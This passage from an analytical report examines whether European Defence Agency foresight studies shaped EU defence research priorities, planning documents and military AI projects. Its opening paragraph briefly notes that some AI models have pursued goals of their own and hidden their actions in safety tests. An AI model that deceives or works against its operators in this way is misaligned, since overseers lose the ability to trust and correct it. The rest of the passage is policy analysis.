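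"Future Corp." comes closest to describing a system that acts against its operators' intent. It describes AI going wrong in only a few sentences, in which the system deviates, nobody knows why, and soldiers receive bad advice. This could be an ordinary malfunction, since nothing suggests that the system has a goal of its own or hides what it is doing, as some models have done in safety tests. It was still a good starting point for a scenario, but the organisers did not choose it as one of the ten. In 2023 Isdefe listed unpredictable behaviour, cyberattacks and dependence on data as risks, but did not discuss deception by the system itself. Participants may have raised such ideas in 2021, but the full list is not public.

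The agency's film survey also included a date for AI surpassing human intelligence, but as an illustration, not a finding. The European Defence Agency gave *The Terminator* as an example of a film that expected a technology too soon, and asked participants for others. It wrote that "the singularity" had not happened yet and "is foreseen to take place around 2045". It gave no source for that date, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made popular.

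Some current forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is closer to the film survey's sense of the singularity.

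Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by the research organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could still be wrong by years, but a defence plan for 2040 needs to work if they are even roughly right, and neither study tests that possibility.

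AI that speeds up research would also make it harder to treat the nine technologies as developing in parallel, because progress in AI could bring forward new materials, quantum devices and biotechnology. "TechUtopia", written in 2021, describes a similar process with quantum computing instead of AI, in which quantum computers improve quantum computing and then design fusion reactors. In 2023 Isdefe noted that technological change was getting faster, but did not consider AI as a cause.

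### The dispute over how the EU presents military AI

The AI page in the 2023 assessment ends with a warning that a gap in developing the technology might be a significant threat to security and defence. Some outside researchers think this way of presenting AI makes military development seem more necessary than it is.

Csernatoni (2023), in *Weaponizing Innovation?*, examined EU programmes for military AI, including the agency's. She argued that the EU had no strategic vision setting out its position on the technology and on responsible military use, so its projects risked becoming fragmented. She also thought that bringing AI into security and defence across the EU legitimised a "geopolitical and militaristic imaginary of innovation", a shared picture of the future in which technological progress serves rivalry between powers. This picture might conflict with the EU's promise of trustworthy,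 human-centred AI.

Three years later, Csernatoni (2026) repeated her first criticism in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, writing that Brussels had been acting without a broader plan and that this undermined its readiness and credibility. According to IntelliNews' *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns*, she considered major projects on air defence, border surveillance and satellites to be fragmented.

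Justinas Lingevicius, who studied how the EU discusses military AI, found that the EU presents itself as a promoter of norms and international cooperation, but also associates military AI with future power and advanced defence capabilities. The 2023 assessment similarly calls for legislation on autonomous weapons, but also predicts that the need to respond to an adversary's weapons will drive the debate.

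It is reasonable for the agency's studies to treat AI mainly as a military capability, because the agency exists to identify military needs and other countries are developing AI for military use. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, argued that Russia's war on Ukraine had shown AI's critical role in intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber operations. China and the United States were competing for the lead, and Russia was investing heavily. An army that faces AI-guided drones needs some defence against them, whatever its government would prefer.

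That case is strong enough to justify research on military AI, but it doesn't show which kinds to build. Europe could respond to an enemy's autonomous drones with better jamming or automated air defence, without letting its own machines choose human targets. The 2023 warning about falling behind doesn't separate these uses, and the assessment contains no comparable analysis of the danger of fielding AI too soon. Csernatoni's criticism is fair on this point, although she was writing about EU policy as a whole, before the assessment appeared.

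Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI's rapid development, civilian uses and effect on states' strategic calculations encourage the perception that governments must trade ethics and law for security. She proposed confidence-building measures, steps that countries take to reduce mistrust, as a way forward while global negotiations are deadlocked. A foresight exercise could test such measures by giving the same fictional crisis to two groups, one with an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear decisions and one without it. The 2021 writers had imagined both successful arms control and AI in charge of nuclear weapons, so the agency already had material for this test.

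## Did the conclusions shape research priorities and the Strategic Context Cases?

The best evidence that foresight influenced a decision is an agency record that planners used the findings. A stated intention is weaker evidence, because planners may not do what the agency promised. A resemblance, such as a drone project that looks like one of the scenarios, is weaker still, because armed forces often have several reasons to want the same thing. The agency has published many intentions, and resemblances are easy to find. The best-documented use of the findings is in the preparation of the 2023 long-term assessment.

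### From the scenarios to the 22 priorities

When the agency announced that assessment in October 2023, it wrote that the fictional conflicts had been based partly on its Technology Watch and Foresight activities and on official work on long-term trends. It said this material gave the planners a consistent view of how mature each technology would be and helped to avoid "ineffective science fiction effects". This was a sensible use of the foresight exercise, although the exercise's own preparatory reading included science fiction. The dates are consistent with the agency's account, since the tabletop exercises took place in June and September 2022, after the 2021 events had ended.

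But the statement covers the whole activity, including the text mining of scientific publications, and does not identify any idea that the scenario writers took from the 2021 exercise. They could, for instance, have used the text mining to judge the maturity of quantum sensors and ignored the experts' ten scenarios. The announcement mentions the software-based battlefield only in a separate passage on the 2021 exercise's findings.

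The European Defence Agency wrote that the assessment informed "part of" the priorities that ministers approved on 14 November 2023, without specifying which part. The priorities are grouped by military need rather than by technology. According to the agency, fourteen belong to the five domains of land, air, sea, space and cyberspace, and the other eight are strategic enablers and force multipliers. AI has no group of its own and is included as a means of meeting other needs. The agency has treated it this way since. In 2025, for example, its innovation hub tested AI that supports decisions in air and missile defence.

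The war in Ukraine was a more visible influence. Pugnet reported in *EU Revises Defense Equipment Priorities In Light Of Ukraine War* that the revision reflected a need for more conventional equipment and for tactics against drones. Drones show how hard it is to separate the two influences. The long-term assessment had called for defences against drone swarms after 2040, but by late 2023 ministers could see drones destroying vehicles in Ukraine every day and would have wanted protection from them even without any foresight work.

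The priorities were then supposed to drive "capability-led research and innovation activities" and inform the research agenda, according to defence-industry.eu's *EU Defence Ministers agree to prioritise 22 military capabilities*. This intention was announced on the day of the decision.

### What the Strategic Context Cases were for

The Strategic Context Cases (SCCs) belong to the previous round of planning. The capability directors wanted the 11 priorities of 2018 to lead to joint projects that would close known gaps and help national forces fit together better. In November 2018 they told the agency to produce a first edition of the SCCs by June 2019, and it delivered one for each priority on time.

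The agency wrote them with national experts, the EU Military Committee and the EU Military Staff. It asked industry about technical solutions, and it met NATO staff to avoid duplicating the alliance's planning. A fact sheet from the European Defence Agency sets out six planned chapters. The first four made up Part One, which the directors endorsed in 2019:

1. the political background and scope
2. a map of European capabilities, with current and planned activities
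3. the main obstacles to coherence in the short, medium and long term
4. "avenues of approach", meaning broad ways to close the gaps over the same three periods

Part Two, due in February 2020, was to suggest a work programme that the agency could support. Chapter 5 would give the objectives, and chapter 6 would describe the activities in general terms, including some already under way. New activities would still need a decision by the Steering Board.

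SCCs linked to OSRA and the KSAs, so a planner could start from a military shortage and find both the research that might solve it and the industrial skills Europe would need. An SCC could have included AI through its OSRA links even where the priority did not mention it.

Foresight fitted most obviously into the module "Innovative technologies for enhanced future military capabilities". This was part of a priority on cross-domain capabilities, which also had modules on testing European equipment and on the EU's ability to operate autonomously, meaning without outside help. The fact sheet's list of modules does not mention AI, although it includes unmanned land vehicles and information management.

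The first edition of the SCCs and the updates that the agency planned for June 2020 came too early to use the 2021 exercise. The agency called the SCCs "living documents", so a later update could have included the exercise's findings, but there was little time for one before ministers replaced the 11 priorities in November 2023. The agency had also left the SCCs off its lists of documents that the exercise was meant to inform. The only evidence that the exercise shaped the SCCs is therefore that the dates allow it.

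### Did the roadmaps replace them?

Priority Implementation Roadmaps (PIRs) now fulfil much of the SCCs' role. Like the SCCs, they start from an agreed priority and set out solutions for the short, medium and long term. In its annual report for 2025, the European Defence Agency described the PIRs and the Coordinated Annual Review on Defence (CARD), its review of national defence plans, as ways of implementing the 22 priorities, but did not list the SCCs among them.

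The PIRs have very probably replaced the SCCs in practice, although the agency did not call them a replacement when it described them. The SCCs were tied to 11 priorities that no longer apply, and the agency would have little reason to maintain two sets of documents for the same purpose.

Member states endorsed 16 PIRs in 2024. In 2025 an expert group developed another, on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 17 PIRs for 22 priorities, either some PIRs cover more than one priority or others were still to come.

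The main change from the SCCs to the PIRs is who writes them. The agency prepared the SCCs in consultation with governments. National experts and planners write the PIRs within the agency's working bodies, and 18 expert groups are responsible for them. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since the European Parliament's research service called the PIRs "European Defence Agency-led" in a briefing (EPRS, 2026). According to the same briefing, planned coalitions of countries would build on the PIRs when choosing joint projects.

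The PIRs are a good place to look for the influence of foresight because they include long-term solutions and lead towards spending. Officially, however, foresight enters the agency's four-phase planning system earlier. The study of trends in technology, industry and politics belongs to the first phase, when governments set priorities. The PIRs belong to the second, when experts turn those priorities into business cases. The third and fourth phases cover programmes and their execution. An idea from a foresight study may be reworded in the first phase and still shape a project in the third, so a missing citation does not prove that the idea had no effect.

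### The case of air-to-air refuelling

In-flight refuelling is the SCC example that can be traced furthest. It lets aircraft fly further and stay in the air longer, but European air forces have long had too few tankers. The 2019 SCC suggested making existing tankers more available in the short term and joining multinational programmes in the medium term. Its long-term aim was to develop automated or autonomous refuelling.

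Defence Online (2023) later reported that the agency had begun a project with that aim, a two-year, €4 million effort led by Spain with Germany to automate the hose-and-drogue method, in which a tanker trails a flexible hose with a basket at the end and the aircraft behind connects a probe to it. The partners included Airbus, the Spanish technology company GMV and the German Aerospace Center. They planned flight tests in 2024 with an Airbus A330 tanker and Tornado jets.

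According to the European Defence Agency, the partners finished this phase in 2025 after two flight tests, and the agency's Steering Board approved a second phase on fully autonomous refuelling. In October 2026 the agency announced that Belgium was joining Spain and Germany to test the refuelling of drones. Osborne, in *European Defense Agency Aerial Refueling Studies Expand To Uncrewed System Needs*, also described uncrewed aircraft as the focus of the new phase.

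Reports differ on who is paying for the drone refuelling project. Comoglio (2026), in *EDA Launches 8M Euro Phase Two Autonomous UAV Refueling Project*, wrote that the agency was committing €8 million. Valduga (2026), in *Europa avança para reabastecer drones militares em pleno voo sem intervenção humana*, wrote that the three countries were investing the money. Valduga is probably right, because joint projects have their own budgets and €8 million would be about a tenth of the agency's 2027 budget.

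A 2019 SCC included an aim, one project pursued it, and a larger project followed. This sequence looks like the result of a planning system, but there are several other explanations.

The refuelling shortage was known long before 2019. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Ministers Commit to Capability Programmes* (2013) records that in November 2013 ministers launched a refuelling programme to address shortfalls in recent operations and, at the same meeting, a programme on remotely piloted aircraft. Any engineer who knew about both could have thought of combining them.

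Airbus also had an interest in work on automatic refuelling whatever the SCC recommended, because it sells tankers and was a partner in the agency's project. In March 2023 it flew a tanker with several target drones to test autonomous guidance and control, and reported that it had reached this stage within a year (Airbus, 2023). Osborne noted in *Auto'Mate Flight Trials Advance Airbus Aerial Refueling Road Map* that the company had already developed and certified an automatic refuelling capability.

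GMV gave a third explanation, writing that the agency collects member states' interests through the CapTechs and sets them out in roadmaps, and that the project matched those interests. This process relies on the research networks and does not require an SCC or a foresight study.

The SCC may still have helped, for example by persuading Spain and Germany that automation deserved joint funding. To show this, the agency would need a project proposal or minutes that relied on the SCC. Even then, the evidence would trace the influence to 2019, before the foresight exercise. The second phase resembles the 2021 scenario on unmanned platforms, but so did a great many other military projects by 2026.

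### The research agenda

The European Defence Agency promised in 2021 that the exercise would inform later updates of OSRA, and in 2023 that the long-term assessment would inform future research activities. When the agency updated OSRA in 2025, it linked the agenda to the Hub for European Defence Innovation (HEDI), its unit for testing new technology with armed forces. The update's aim of serving long-term needs fits both promises, but the agency's description of the update does not mention either study.

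Comparing old and new TBBs would be a better test. The European Defence Agency's *OSRA Technology Building Blocks* lists 136 of them. Two mention AI by name, one on processing information and one on supporting decisions. Many others depend on it to some degree, including those on autonomous cyber response, target recognition and cooperation between people and autonomous systems. Some TBBs, such as those on human performance enhancement and on virtual and augmented reality, closely resemble the 2021 scenarios.

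The list is undated but almost certainly older than the 2025 update, because energy still appears as a working group and there is no space group, although the agency had a space CapTech by 2025. If the list is also older than the 2021 exercise, it may have influenced the exercise rather than the reverse. The organisers asked participants to connect their ideas to existing TBBs, which would encourage them to think in the same categories.

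One recorded change came in 2025, when the simulation CapTech added swarm operations and quantum-based simulation to its TBBs. Swarms appeared in the 2021 results and again in the 2023 assessment, and both studies covered quantum technology, so foresight may have influenced the change. It could equally reflect the many swarm projects already under way, such as the navigation CapTech's project on swarms of unmanned vehicles, which completed its first phase the same year. A stated reason for the change in the revised TBB would settle the question.

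The agency was also preparing an action plan on EDTs in 2021. Because that work overlapped with the exercise, similar wording in the two would not show which influenced the other, or whether both drew on the agency's existing list of technologies.

### AI plans and current studies

The European Defence Agency has a separate action plan on AI, which it mentioned in connection with a meeting on autonomous systems in Tallinn in November 2025. At the meeting, governments, NATO, Ukraine and industry discussed how to move faster from research to deployment. According to the agency, participants stressed trustworthy AI, along with secure and high-quality data, standard training methods and robust testing.

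The white paper on trustworthy AI, which ministries approved in December 2024 and the agency published in May 2025, deals with concerns raised in the foresight work. The 2021 participants had asked how to certify autonomous weapons as robust, and the 2023 assessment had found standards for checking AI inadequate. This match is closer than most because it concerns a particular problem rather than just a popular technology. But the idea of trustworthy AI was already well established in the EU. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published ethics guidelines under that name in 2019, so defence officials could have found the idea without a foresight exercise.

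In its annual report, which appeared in spring 2026, the agency also described several studies and projects on AI:

| Work | Status in the annual report |
|---|---|
| Study on generative AI for defence | To be launched |
| Study on integrating AI in air combat | Under way |
| Study on AI in missiles and munitions | Under way |
| Study on AI-based forecasting of weather on Earth and in space | Progressed significantly in 2025 |
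| Project on prototyping stealth drones with AI | Launched in 2025 |

The study on generative AI is the most informative about foresight. Neither the 2021 exercise nor the 2023 assessment had clearly anticipated general-purpose models, yet the information CapTech chose to study them, probably because its members had seen what commercial models could do. The research agenda can therefore include an important technology that foresight missed, but in this case it did so late. More than three years after the release of ChatGPT, the agency still described the study as planned.

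The air combat study is more closely connected to long-term planning. It is the first contract under a framework for assessing how EDTs will affect air superiority in the medium and long term. Foresight is meant to raise such questions, and the agency is now paying specialists to examine this one in more detail than was possible in the 2023 assessment's single page on AI. However, the agency presented the study as part of its work on air defence and did not trace it to the assessment.

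The focus on air defence also had a more immediate cause. In late 2024, 19 defence ministers signed a letter of intent on integrated air and missile defence, and the agency prioritised helping them carry it out. The 2025 test of AI decision support fits that commitment at least as well as it fits the 2023 vision of AI coordinating sensors and weapons.

### What ministers decided in 2026

Ministers have given the agency a larger role in research. In May 2024 they made joint research, technology and innovation one of its core tasks, according to Agence Europe's *European defence ministers approve long-term EDA review for 2024*. The plan they backed on 12 May 2026 puts "scaling up research, technology and innovation" first among its lines of action.

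On 28 September 2026 the European Defence Agency announced that member states had approved its strengthening. The agency said this would initially mean expanding operational experiments, in which armed forces try out new technology, so that emerging technologies reach them sooner. Its *Countdown to 2030* (2026) adds that HEDI will become a full defence innovation centre, partly because the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly an idea can reach the battlefield. Agence Europe's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening* reported that the agency had 235 staff in December 2025 and expected 50 more by the end of 2026, with further phases in 2027 and 2028.

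More researchers and larger experiments could make it easier to put foresight into practice. A team could use real equipment to test part of a claim from 2021, such as the idea that software will matter more than the platform. However, the decision does not require this, and there is pressure to focus on nearer-term needs. In 2025 EU leaders agreed on nine Priority Capability Areas, aiming for readiness by 2030. According to the European Defence Agency's *How nine defence priorities help prepare EU defence for 2030*, these are areas where shortages are serious, investment needs are large or countries could gain by working together.

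In November 2026, ministers endorsed eight opportunities for cooperation, which Nordic Defence Sector listed as space-based early warning, strategic air transport, a secure defence cloud, cruise missiles, rocket artillery, unmanned ground vehicles, protection against drones and long-range air defence missiles. Several of these match trends in the 2023 assessment, especially the growing reliance on space and the need for layered defences.

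The agency has recorded a source other than foresight for its work on unmanned ground vehicles. It commissioned a study of lessons from the war in Ukraine and used the findings to write a concept paper on gaps and possible joint work. The agency named the study, the paper and the subject of the proposals that followed, but similar documentation is mostly missing for foresight.
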